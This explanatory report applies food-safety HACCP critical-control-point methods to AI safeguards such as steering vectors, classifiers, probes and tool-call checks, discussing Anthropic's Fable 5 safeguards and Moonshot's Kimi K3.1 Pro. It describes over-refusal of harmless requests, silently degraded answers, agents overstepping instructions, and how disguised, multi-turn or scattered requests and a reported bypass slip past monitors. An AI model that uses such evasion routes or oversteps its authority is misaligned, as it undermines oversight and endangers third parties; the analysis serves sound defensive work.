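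Steering can be selective in some models. A fourth method, AlphaSteer, raised refusals of harmful requests from 40.1% to 92.5% on a Qwen model with three billion parameters, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.4% to 5.8%. It also lowered that model's MMLU score by 4.9 points. Results for one model are a poor guide to another, however, and on Llama AlphaSteer wrongly refused 26% of the harmless requests.

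### Directions that interfere with each other

Steering a model for one purpose can undo work done to make it safe. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three older open models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The steering worked, but Llama-3-8B also went from answering 2% of plainly worded harmful requests to answering 38.5%. Even steering Llama-2-7B to write its answers in JSON, a format for structured data, raised the share of these harmful requests it answered from 0% to 11.5%.

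Xiong and colleagues trace the effect of steering on refusals to the first few words of the answer. Safety training often works by making the model open with a refusal, and once it has opened with something else, it tends to keep answering. Steering towards compliance, or towards the opening bracket of a JSON file, makes that opening refusal less likely. Coding assistants often have to write structured output, so a team might add steering for formatting without realising that it needs a safety review.

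The damage can also spread to other subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier research in which vectors that pushed a model towards writing vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common side effects are in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a measurable effect. Most effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and many reflected a shift between longer and shorter answers. In one model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

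These effects aren't always symmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Two vectors that each passed a test alone could therefore behave differently together, so the team has to test the combination it plans to run.

Researchers disagree about whether a simpler check, measuring how much a steering vector overlaps with the refusal direction, could replace the test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found partial overlap and used it to explain changes in how often attacks succeed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites research in which the overlap predicted the loss of safety, and proposes learning which part of a vector causes that loss and removing it. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the overlap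 and the measured effect on refusal. The results may differ because of the vectors and models in each study. A large overlap is a reason for concern, but a small one doesn't show that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues' own forecasting method correctly predicted the direction of major side effects in 68% to 78% of cases, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test first but not to replace the test.

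### Can strength serve as a critical limit?

To work as a pasteurisation temperature does, steering strength would need a tested link to the share of harmful answers that it prevents.

Ong and colleagues found that behaviour changed almost in proportion to steering strength within the range where the text remained coherent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used the smallest strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping wrong refusals below a set level. Similarly, a food company sets a cooking temperature high enough to control the hazard without ruining the product.

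A steering strength means little outside the model and vector for which it was measured. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a Gemma model refused about 34% of attacks at a strength of 10, while the GPT-OSS model refused 53% at a strength of 400. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that steering towards refusal had a larger effect on Llama models than on Gemma models. Scaling the vector to the typical size of a model's activations helps, but when Ong and colleagues did this, the usable range still varied substantially between models.

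Stronger steering does not reliably make a model safer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes research in which steering towards some concepts had the opposite effect, and in which stronger steering increasingly reduced performance.

A more basic problem is that strength is a setting, like the dial on a pasteuriser, whereas a critical limit applies to a measurement taken from the process. A log can show that the software added the vector, but not that the answer was safe. Capping does provide a projection that can be measured and compared with a bound, but the formula forces the projection up to that bound, so measuring it again at the same point confirms only that the code ran.

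Steering needs a separate check on its results. An input filter, a probe or an output classifier produces a verdict that staff can compare with the text, but fixed steering produces no verdict, and conditional steering records only that its condition was met. To learn whether the steered answers are safe, an operator has to examine them, for instance with an output classifier or by having people review a sample.

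To justify a limit, an operator would need to run the same harmful and harmless requests at several strengths, have an independent judge grade the finished answers, and see how both kinds of error change. The harmful requests would have to include new ones that attackers developed against the steered model. The results would apply to only one configuration, and Xiong and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

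Changing the model is another reason to retest, although a direction can still work after some retraining. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty direction from the original Llama and applied it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The copy's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%. But none of these studies has shown that a given strength blocks a known share of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, so steering strength can't yet serve as a critical limit for that hazard.

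### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic announced a use of steering in a public product when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The aim was to reduce the risk that the model could help other developers build frontier AI, for example by designing training infrastructure or specialised chips. The original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said that new safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (which retrains a small number of weights). The model would still answer, and users would not be told that its effectiveness had been limited.

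Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 in every 10,000 requests (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what its user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic already told users when its cybersecurity and biology safeguards had acted.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. In the apps, a flagged request now goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice. In the standard developer interface, the service blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has opted into the fallback model. The company apologized, telling *Wired* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

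The company had reasons for both the restriction and the secrecy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that speeding up other developers could produce systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but they do little to stop those most willing to break them.

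Anthropic defended the secrecy to developers by saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it gets through, and a classifier that has to withstand this needs a wide margin around the harmful cases. Making the safeguard visible may therefore have increased the number of harmless requests it flags.

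Some critics wanted more than a notice. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune that a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, calls the hidden safeguards a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic may legitimately restrict this use, even for competitive reasons.

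Secrecy also makes the control harder to verify. If a researcher's harmless request sets off a visible safeguard, she can complain, and the company learns of a false positive. With hidden steering, she sees only a poor answer. She may blame her own prompt or, worse, trust the answer and build on it. Outsiders would have had little chance of checking the low false positive rate that Anthropic gave as a reason for secrecy.

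Hidden degradation can also cause failures that its designers don't intend. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures. In a coding assistant, a reasoning failure can lead to a faulty command on a live server. The visible fallback also produces a weaker answer, but the answer comes from a model that Anthropic has tested and released, and the user knows which model wrote it.

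## Deciding which control points are critical

A service can run an input filter, a probe, steering and an output classifier at the same time, but not all of them need the close attention that a critical control point (CCP) gets. A team can find the steps that do by applying the decision tree in the Codex Alimentarius to one significant hazard at one step at a time.

### The four questions

1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard at this step? If yes, the step is not a CCP.
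2. Does a specific control measure for the hazard exist at this step? If no, the step is not a CCP, and the team moves on to later steps.
3. Will a later step prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If yes, that later step should be the CCP.
4. Can this step itself prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If yes, it is a CCP. If no, the company has to modify the step, the process or the product.

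In the dairy, chilling the raw milk doesn't kill *Coxiella*, so the team looks at later steps. Pasteurisation is a CCP because hygiene can't control the bacterium, heat is a specific measure against it, no later step would kill the survivors, and the heat reduces it to an acceptable level.

An early draft of the tree could have given the wrong result here because it included a question about whether contamination occurs or increases at the step. According to a Codex Alimentarius drafting paper, a user could answer no at the pasteuriser, because the bacteria are already in the milk, and conclude that pasteurisation isn't a CCP. The drafters removed the question. The published text presents the tree as an example and lets teams use other tools or consult experts, so a team that gets an odd result should doubt the tree as well as the process.

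Two of the questions depend on what level of harm is acceptable. Food companies can often take this level from regulations, but an AI provider has to choose its own for cyberattacks. The earlier estimate for the coding assistant was 100 to 1,000 harmful cases a day if nothing stopped them. Suppose the team will accept at most 10 a day.

### A worksheet for the coding assistant

The worksheet below covers disguised requests for help with a cyberattack. The help can leave the service as text that the user reads or as a command that the assistant runs. We assume for now that the last check on each of these exits is good enough by itself.

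| Step | Do prerequisites control it? | Is there a specific measure here? | Does a later step control it? | Does this step control it? | CCP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No, users find prompts that get around it | No, only the training itself | – | – | No |
| Input filter | No | Yes, it can block the prompt | Yes, the checks on output | – | No |
| Probe | No | Yes, it can stop the request or the answer | Yes, the checks on output | – | No |
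| Steering | No | Yes, it can push the model to refuse | Yes, the checks on output | – | No |
| Output classifier | No | Yes, it can withhold text | No, the user reads the text next | Yes, by assumption | Yes, for text |
| Tool-call check | No | Yes, it can hold a command | No, the command runs next | Yes, by assumption | Yes, for commands |

Some models fail the question about prerequisites outright. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without pushback.

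Steering would not be a critical control point even if it were the last step, because no one has shown how much of this hazard a given steering strength removes.

Whether the tool-call check is critical depends on what it looks for. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier judges risky commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company tuned the classifier to catch an agent that oversteps its instructions or makes an honest mistake, so it mainly judges whether the user authorised the action. That suits a hazard such as the mistaken deletion of customer data. But if the user is an intruder who asks the agent to carry out a break-in, the action is authorised, and the same classifier could let it through. To catch this, the tool-call check in the worksheet would also have to consider harm to other people. A team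 therefore needs a separate worksheet for each hazard, even when the steps are the same.

### One critical point or several

A later check follows every earlier step in the worksheet, so only the last check on each exit is a critical control point (CCP). The input filter, probe and steering could then run without critical limits or scheduled monitoring.

That would make sense in a dairy, where the pasteuriser cuts the number of organisms by a factor of 100,000. A classifier with a 10% miss rate cuts harmful answers by only a factor of ten, so matching the pasteuriser would take five such classifiers with independent errors. At 1,000 harmful cases a day, a single classifier lets through 100, which is ten times what the team accepts, so the worksheet's assumption fails.

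Under Codex, if measures at two steps work together to control the same hazard, both steps should be critical control points (CCPs). Suppose the input filter also stops 90% of the harmful cases, and its misses are unrelated to the output classifier's. The 100 cases fall to 10, which the team accepts, so both steps are CCPs.

The same passage also seems to contradict the rule by saying that a step shouldn't be a CCP if another step has a control measure for the hazard. Taken literally, that would disqualify both the input filter and the output classifier, because they control the same hazard at different steps.

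The definition of a CCP helps to decide between the two readings. Control at the step has to be essential, so the team can check whether the hazard would exceed the acceptable level without that step. In OpenAI's image test, for example, the prompt check alone would have let through 156 violating images in standard mode, the image check alone 87, and the two together 27. A team that accepts up to 100 needs only the image check, but if its limit is 50, it needs both. These counts already include any tendency of the two checks to miss the same images, so the calculation doesn't assume independence.

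Which control points are critical also depends on the estimated number of harmful cases. If only 100 a day reach the coding assistant, the output classifier alone reduces them to 10, and the input filter isn't critical. If 1,000 a day reach it, both controls are critical. A team that can't tell where it falls in that range should treat both as critical.

### What makes a good place for a control

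Filling in the worksheet means checking, at every step, what the control can read, whether it can still prevent the harm, whether it is practical to run on all traffic, and whether every route passes through the control.

Later steps usually offer more information, but a control can work better with only part of it. Anthropic gives its tool-call classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The explanations might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results could include a retrieved page with planted instructions. When the developers included both, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. When they gave it only the agent's commands, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

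A later control can prevent the harm only if someone can undo the action. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project have to wait for the classifier.

A CCP has to cover every item, so the compute used by the check that runs on everything matters most. In their two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues ran a small classifier on all exchanges and sent about 10% of them to a larger one that used roughly three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33 on every exchange and the larger one adds an average of 0.10. The small classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the total. A later version with a probe as its first stage used about an eighth as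 much compute.

Coverage is easy to overestimate because users and customers can create ways around a control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 5% of command-line users had told the agent to run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing. Auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. But when it became the default for individual and team plans that August, it remained optional for enterprise customers, the developer interface and third-party clouds. A worksheet that called the tool-call check a CCP would therefore have been correct for only some customers.

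When one agent delegates work to another, its instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks authorised to a classifier that monitors only the second agent. Anthropic also runs the check when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

### Streaming, irreversible commands and scattered requests

When a service streams text, a check on the finished answer has the most information but comes too late. Unlike a food company, which can recall a product from shops, the service can't take back a script that the user has already copied. The output classifier can therefore be the last effective step only if the service holds back text until the classifier has checked it. Otherwise, the input filter and the probe have to control the hazard, because no effective step follows them.

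A service could also compromise by streaming answers to prompts that score very low on the input filter and holding back the rest. The filter would then be a CCP as well, because it would determine which answers get the stronger check. The relevant miss rate would be the one at this lower threshold, because a harmful prompt that scores below it gets no effective check on its answer.

An irreversible command has a clear last moment for a check, just before it runs. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that asking the user for approval at that point works poorly. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in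 a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own data at stake, so people at work might be more careful, but ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. The human approval step was hardly essential in this experiment. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two checks together would have missed 110 commands, compared with 116 for auto mode alone.

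A miss rate of 11% is still high for irreversible commands, and the company continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice can be consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and deliberate. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission prompts, which suggests they pay more attention when they are asked less often and about something larger.

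Scattered requests are harder to detect. An attacker might ask for 20 small pieces of code over several weeks, each of which a student could plausibly want. Even an exchange classifier that makes no mistakes on individual conversations can miss the attack, because the harmful purpose is visible only across conversations.

One remedy is to judge a larger unit. Anthropic's tool-call classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and when the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. A provider can also review an account's whole history. But if that review flags the attacker after the twelfth request, he already has 12 of the 20 pieces, and the review prevents the attack only if he needs the rest. If he spreads the requests over several accounts that the provider can't link, no single account's history contains all the evidence. The worksheet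 may therefore identify no CCP for this hazard.

### The resemblance to end-product testing

HACCP's founders wanted to stop relying on tests of finished food, and Codex still contrasts the method with "relying mainly on end-product testing". An output classifier tests a finished product. If the decision tree makes the classifier the main CCP, HACCP seems to bring back the practice it was meant to replace.

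The old practice relied on samples, whereas a classifier checks every item, like the metal detector that the FDA accepts as a critical control point. A laboratory that tests one package in 100 finds about 1% of the contaminated packages, even if its test is perfect. A classifier that checks every answer and misses 10% of the harmful ones finds the other 90%.

A classifier that reads every answer doesn't make up for weak safeguards earlier in the pipeline. As with bacteria in raw milk, the number of harmful answers that get through depends on how many arrive, so a rise in the classifier's miss rate does more damage when refusal training is weak. The classifier's miss rate is also more likely to rise than a metal detector's, because attackers adapt.

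The word "mainly" in the Codex text is therefore important. An output classifier can be a CCP, but the plan shouldn't rely almost entirely on it. The team still has reason to improve refusal training and to filter prompts, even where the answer to the question about later steps means it doesn't have to treat those measures as critical.

### When no step passes

If no step can control a significant hazard, Codex calls for a change to the product or process. The team then has to do a new hazard analysis and go through the decision tree again. For an AI service, the change usually means removing a capability or restricting who can use it.

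Removing a capability can be simple when it depends on a tool. To prevent the mistaken deletion, the company can give the assistant a login that can read the live database but can't delete from it. The assistant may still confuse the live server with the test copy, but the server will reject the delete command. Restricting access works better for the scattered requests. If only verified customers can ask for exploit code, someone who opens ten accounts has to pass ten identity checks.

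Skills that a model has learned are harder to remove. Moonshot AI faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The company was about to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) notes that a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards after publishing the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without an input filter, a probe or an output classifier. Of the controls in the worksheet, only refusal training would remain, and Kimi K3 had shown that refusal training could provide very little protection.

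Moonshot therefore changed the product. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

To measure the effect of removing the material, Moonshot trained versions of the model with and without it, then tested them on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw. The table includes two more models that Constantin (2026) lists in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

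| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solves four tasks in five, so in absolute terms the removal doesn't amount to control. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, since finding flaws to fix takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit. People who have the weights can also train the model further on security material, which might restore some of the lost ability.

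Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro against models that were already available. The company told Baptista that it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier adds that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Closed models are a poor comparison because their developers can still put filters and identity checks around them. DeepSeek's model is a better comparison because anyone could already download it, and it makes removing the security material look more useful. K3.1 Pro would have been clearly better than DeepSeek's model at these tasks if the material had been kept, but it now scores slightly lower.

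Moonshot could have achieved a larger reduction by removing more coding data and accepting a worse programming assistant, or by keeping the weights private and offering the model only through its own service. With private weights, it could have used every control in the worksheet. But keeping the weights private would also put defenders at some disadvantage because, as Moonshot argues, open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

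## Setting thresholds and critical limits

In the worksheet for the coding assistant, the output classifier is critical for text and the tool-call check is critical for commands. The team has to set decision thresholds and critical limits for both. A decision threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item, while a critical limit shows whether the classifier itself is under control. People easily confuse the two because both are cut-offs. If a software fault sends half the answers around the classifier, even a well-chosen threshold has no effect on those answers.

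### Limits for the classifier itself

The table gives possible critical limits for the two checks, with illustrative values.

| Measurement | Critical limit | Possible cause of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers and commands scored before release | 100% | A new route bypasses the classifier |
| Misses on 1,000 planted harmful cases | At most 70 | The classifier has got worse |
| Share of live traffic above the threshold | Between half and twice the usual share | The scores have drifted |
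| Model version for which the team calibrated a probe | Same as the running model | Someone updated the model but not the probe |
| Threshold in use | Same as the validated one | A configuration error |

The threshold in the last row is a setting to confirm. Codex Alimentarius allows such limits where appropriate and gives a pump setting as an example.

The team can derive the limit on planted cases from the hazard. It accepts 10 missed harmful cases a day, so if about 100 reach the classifier, the miss rate can be at most 10%. The limit has to be tighter because a classifier can do better on a sample than it does overall. Suppose the miss rate is normally 5% and doubles to 10%. On 100 planted cases, the classifier would miss 10 or fewer 58% of the time. On 1,000 planted cases with a limit of 70 misses, a classifier with a 5% miss rate would nearly always pass, and one with a 10% miss rate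 would nearly always fail. A service that handles ten million requests a day can easily process 1,000 more. If 1,000 harmful cases a day reached the classifier, though, the acceptable miss rate would be 1%, and a limit of 70 would be far too loose.

Score drift is harder to interpret. If the share of flagged traffic doubles overnight, the cause could be a wave of attacks, a faulty update or a new customer that runs a security training course. Codex Alimentarius advises companies to adjust a process when measurements trend towards a deviation, before it happens. A drift in the assistant's flagged share is a good reason to run the planted cases early.

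### What the metal detector shows

Food guidance doesn't separate the two kinds of number as neatly. Codex Alimentarius defines a critical limit as a criterion that separates acceptable from unacceptable food, which sounds like a decision threshold. FDA's limit for metal detection requires all of the product to pass through an operating detector, which is a limit on the control. It also requires the product that passes to contain no detectable metal, which is a verdict on each package.

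If the temperature in a pasteuriser drops, the control has failed and all the milk flowing through at that moment is suspect, so one measurement is enough to detect both problems. With an inspecting control, a suspect product doesn't mean the control has failed, because a detector that rejects a package is doing what it should.

FDA nevertheless treats a rejected package as a deviation and recommends, among other responses, looking for the source of the metal. That makes sense in a factory, where rejections are rare and usually mean a blade has broken. A service that flags thousands of items a day would have thousands of deviations, most of them false alarms, and staff could overlook a real breakdown among them. An AI provider should therefore adopt only the part of FDA's limit that concerns the detector, and treat flags as normal classifier output.

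The requirement that the metal detector be operating needs strengthening for classifiers. To monitor it, FDA asks only for a check at the start of each day that the detector is in place and operating. Tests with metal samples, at least every four hours, count as verification. The meat inspectors' example from the first section is stricter because the limit itself includes calibration to a standard. This suits classifiers better because a classifier can run normally while its outputs become inaccurate. In Shire and Kim's worst case, a probe kept running after a model update while its false positive rate rose fifteenfold.

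Planted cases can be easier to detect than real hazards. FDA notes that a poorly calibrated metal detector set to find a 2 mm sphere can miss a thinner steel wire up to 24 mm long if the wire passes through at the wrong angle, and it wants the validation study to consider the range of orientations. A plainly worded request for an attack is like the sphere. The probe that Google DeepMind selected for Gemini missed disguised attacks about five times as often as plain ones, so a team that planted only plain requests would greatly overestimate its protection. Covering the range of attacks on the assistant means also planting disguised, long and multi-turn ones, with a separate limit for each type so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

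### A threshold from costs

In principle, the decision threshold follows from what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful, $C_{fp}$ the cost of flagging a harmless item and $C_{miss}$ the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{fp}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $pC_{miss}$. Flagging is cheaper when $pC_{miss} > (1-p)C_{fp}$, which rearranges to

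$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag every request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, including one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. How bad a false alarm is depends on what the user gets instead. A weaker model's answer is usually better for the user than a refusal, so a service that can fall back on a weaker model can set a lower threshold.

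The rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Suppose the developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.99 then means the odds are 99 to 1 that a request is harmful. In live traffic where only one request in 100,000 is harmful, the odds for the same score are about 100,000 times lower, so the probability of harm is about 0.1%. An operator who wants to flag requests with at least a 0.1% chance of harm should therefore set the threshold at 0.99. A threshold of 0.001 would flag far more requests.

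Costs are even harder to estimate. Nobody can say with confidence what a missed cyberattack costs, and one figure has to cover everything from a defaced website to a hospital that can't open its records. The formula is still useful for checking what a threshold chosen another way implies about costs.

### Ten million requests a day

If a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests catches 95 and lets 5 through. The number of false flags depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

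| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | About 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.38% | 95 | About 38,000 | 1 in 401 |

The two rates correspond to results for Anthropic's classifiers, with 0.38% coming from the first version. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% for their final system in December 2025, when they ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures count all refusals, but because attacks are so rare, they are close to the false positive rate. The new design accounts for only part of the drop, since Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

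Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, a person reviewing flags would read more than 50 innocent requests for each attack. At 0.38%, they would read 400, and 33,000 more people a day would have a legitimate request refused.

### Starting from a refusal rate

For most of their thresholds, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed the refusal rate on the WildChat conversations at 0.1%, then measured how well the system withstood attacks. The only exception was the screening stage of their cascade, where they set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

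This seems to reverse the HACCP approach. The Codex milk code sets the temperature according to the reduction in bacteria it requires. A dairy that copied the refusal-rate method would apply the hottest treatment that customers couldn't taste, then count the surviving bacteria.

The usual reply is that a safeguard protects no one if it is never used. According to Cunningham and colleagues, refusals and computing costs made the first version less practical to deploy. Customers who are refused too often can also move to a service with weaker safeguards. Developers can also measure refusals precisely, because harmless conversations are plentiful. A miss rate depends on which attacks they have to test with, so a target such as "miss at most 5%" could give false confidence.

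These are good reasons to cap refusals, but they don't show that the remaining protection is enough. A dairy can't sell milk that tastes burnt either, but if no temperature both kills the bacteria and preserves the taste, it has to change the process or sell something else. The missing step for an AI service is to compare the misses at the 0.1% setting with a level of harm that the company has declared acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues measured the remaining weaknesses through extensive red-teaming, but they reported them as vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and used them to rank systems, without saying what rate would be too high.

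Two designs that meet the same target on a public dataset can also refuse different amounts of customer traffic. When both were set to the same target on WildChat, the older design refused about twice as much real traffic as the exchange classifier.

### Gemini's weights

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{error}_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

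The weight $w_i$ was 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on near-miss questions, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The aim was to almost never flag ordinary prompts, while accepting an occasional false alarm on a near miss. The lowest weight therefore falls on the mistakes that affect the network administrator most. But the data used to choose the thresholds contained no near-miss questions, so the weight of 2 affected only the final comparison of designs.

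A miss can count far more than a false alarm even when the false positive rate has a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, because the two rates have very different denominators. With 100 harmful requests among ten million, one more miss raises the miss rate by a percentage point, while one more false alarm raises the false positive rate by only 0.00001 points. After weighting, a miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss count as much as only about 100 false alarms. Weights that suit today's traffic can therefore undervalue misses if attacks become more common.

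Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but this led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised it to 5. The table compares the results for the design they selected.

| Error | Miss weight of 1 | Miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short near-miss questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
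| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

If attacks are short and undisguised, the change would catch about 8 more a day among the ten million requests and falsely flag about 49,000 more prompts, or roughly 6,000 false alarms for each extra attack caught. The change is worthwhile under the new weights, where a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, but would not have been under the old ones, where it was as bad as 2,000. This calculation is more useful than the averages in the base-rate table because moving a threshold affects only the items near it.

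Weighting errors makes the trade-off explicit, so others can dispute it. But the researchers realized from the miss rates that their first weights were wrong, so they must have had some idea of what miss rate was too high. A HACCP team would write down that limit before choosing the weights.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic based the thresholds for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers on the potential harm. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

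One reason for such a margin is the cost formula. When misses do great harm, the right threshold is low, and most of the requests just above it are harmless. The other is that attackers disguise harmful requests to lower their scores. If a disguise lowers a request's score from 0.9 to 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would let it through, but a threshold of 0.5 would still stop it. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are minor in the sense that they get a user only into the margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful.

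The first public test of this argument came within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work. But exploit code belongs in the high-risk category of Anthropic's list if judged only by the activity, so the bypass looks minor mainly because other models could already do the same.

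Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how much more often.

A dairy can also build in a margin by running its pasteuriser a known number of degrees above the critical limit, and experiments link each temperature to a reduction in bacteria. Anthropic has published no unit for its margin, so outsiders can't check the description "much larger", and without a miss rate no one can tell whether the margin is too small or larger than necessary. The argument also assumes that disguises lower scores only a little. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to get past the margin to specific harmful behaviours, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

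### The biology classifier

Anthropic applied an even wider margin to biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its assessments showed the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked requests, including many from people who only wanted to understand a lab result, went to a less capable model. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

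Anthropic narrowed the safety margin of Fable 5's biology classifier on 7 August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% across its products. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

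Anthropic's only published statement about misses was that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It gave no miss rate from before or after the change. It also did not give the number of fallbacks, so outsiders know how much fallbacks fell but not how common they were before or after the change.

A company can get a reduction like this in two ways. It can raise the threshold of the same classifier, which lets more harmful requests through along with the harmless ones. Or it can train a classifier that separates the two groups better, which can reduce false alarms without adding misses. Anthropic describes the second, which a company would do by rewriting the constitution and training data. But outsiders can't confirm this from the 85% figure. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily biology fallbacks were harmful. Outsiders would see a fall to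 1,500 whether the new classifier still caught all 10 or none of them.

Anthropic may have good reasons to keep details of the classifier's weak spots private, but publishing an overall miss rate on a broadly described set of tests would help attackers very little and would let readers distinguish a better classifier from a more lenient one. Starting strict and relaxing a control as evidence accumulates is sensible. Codex Alimentarius permits this, but calls for a review whenever a change could affect safety, and a new validation where necessary. In this case, the public has seen figures for the benefit of the change but only one sentence about the check on its safety.

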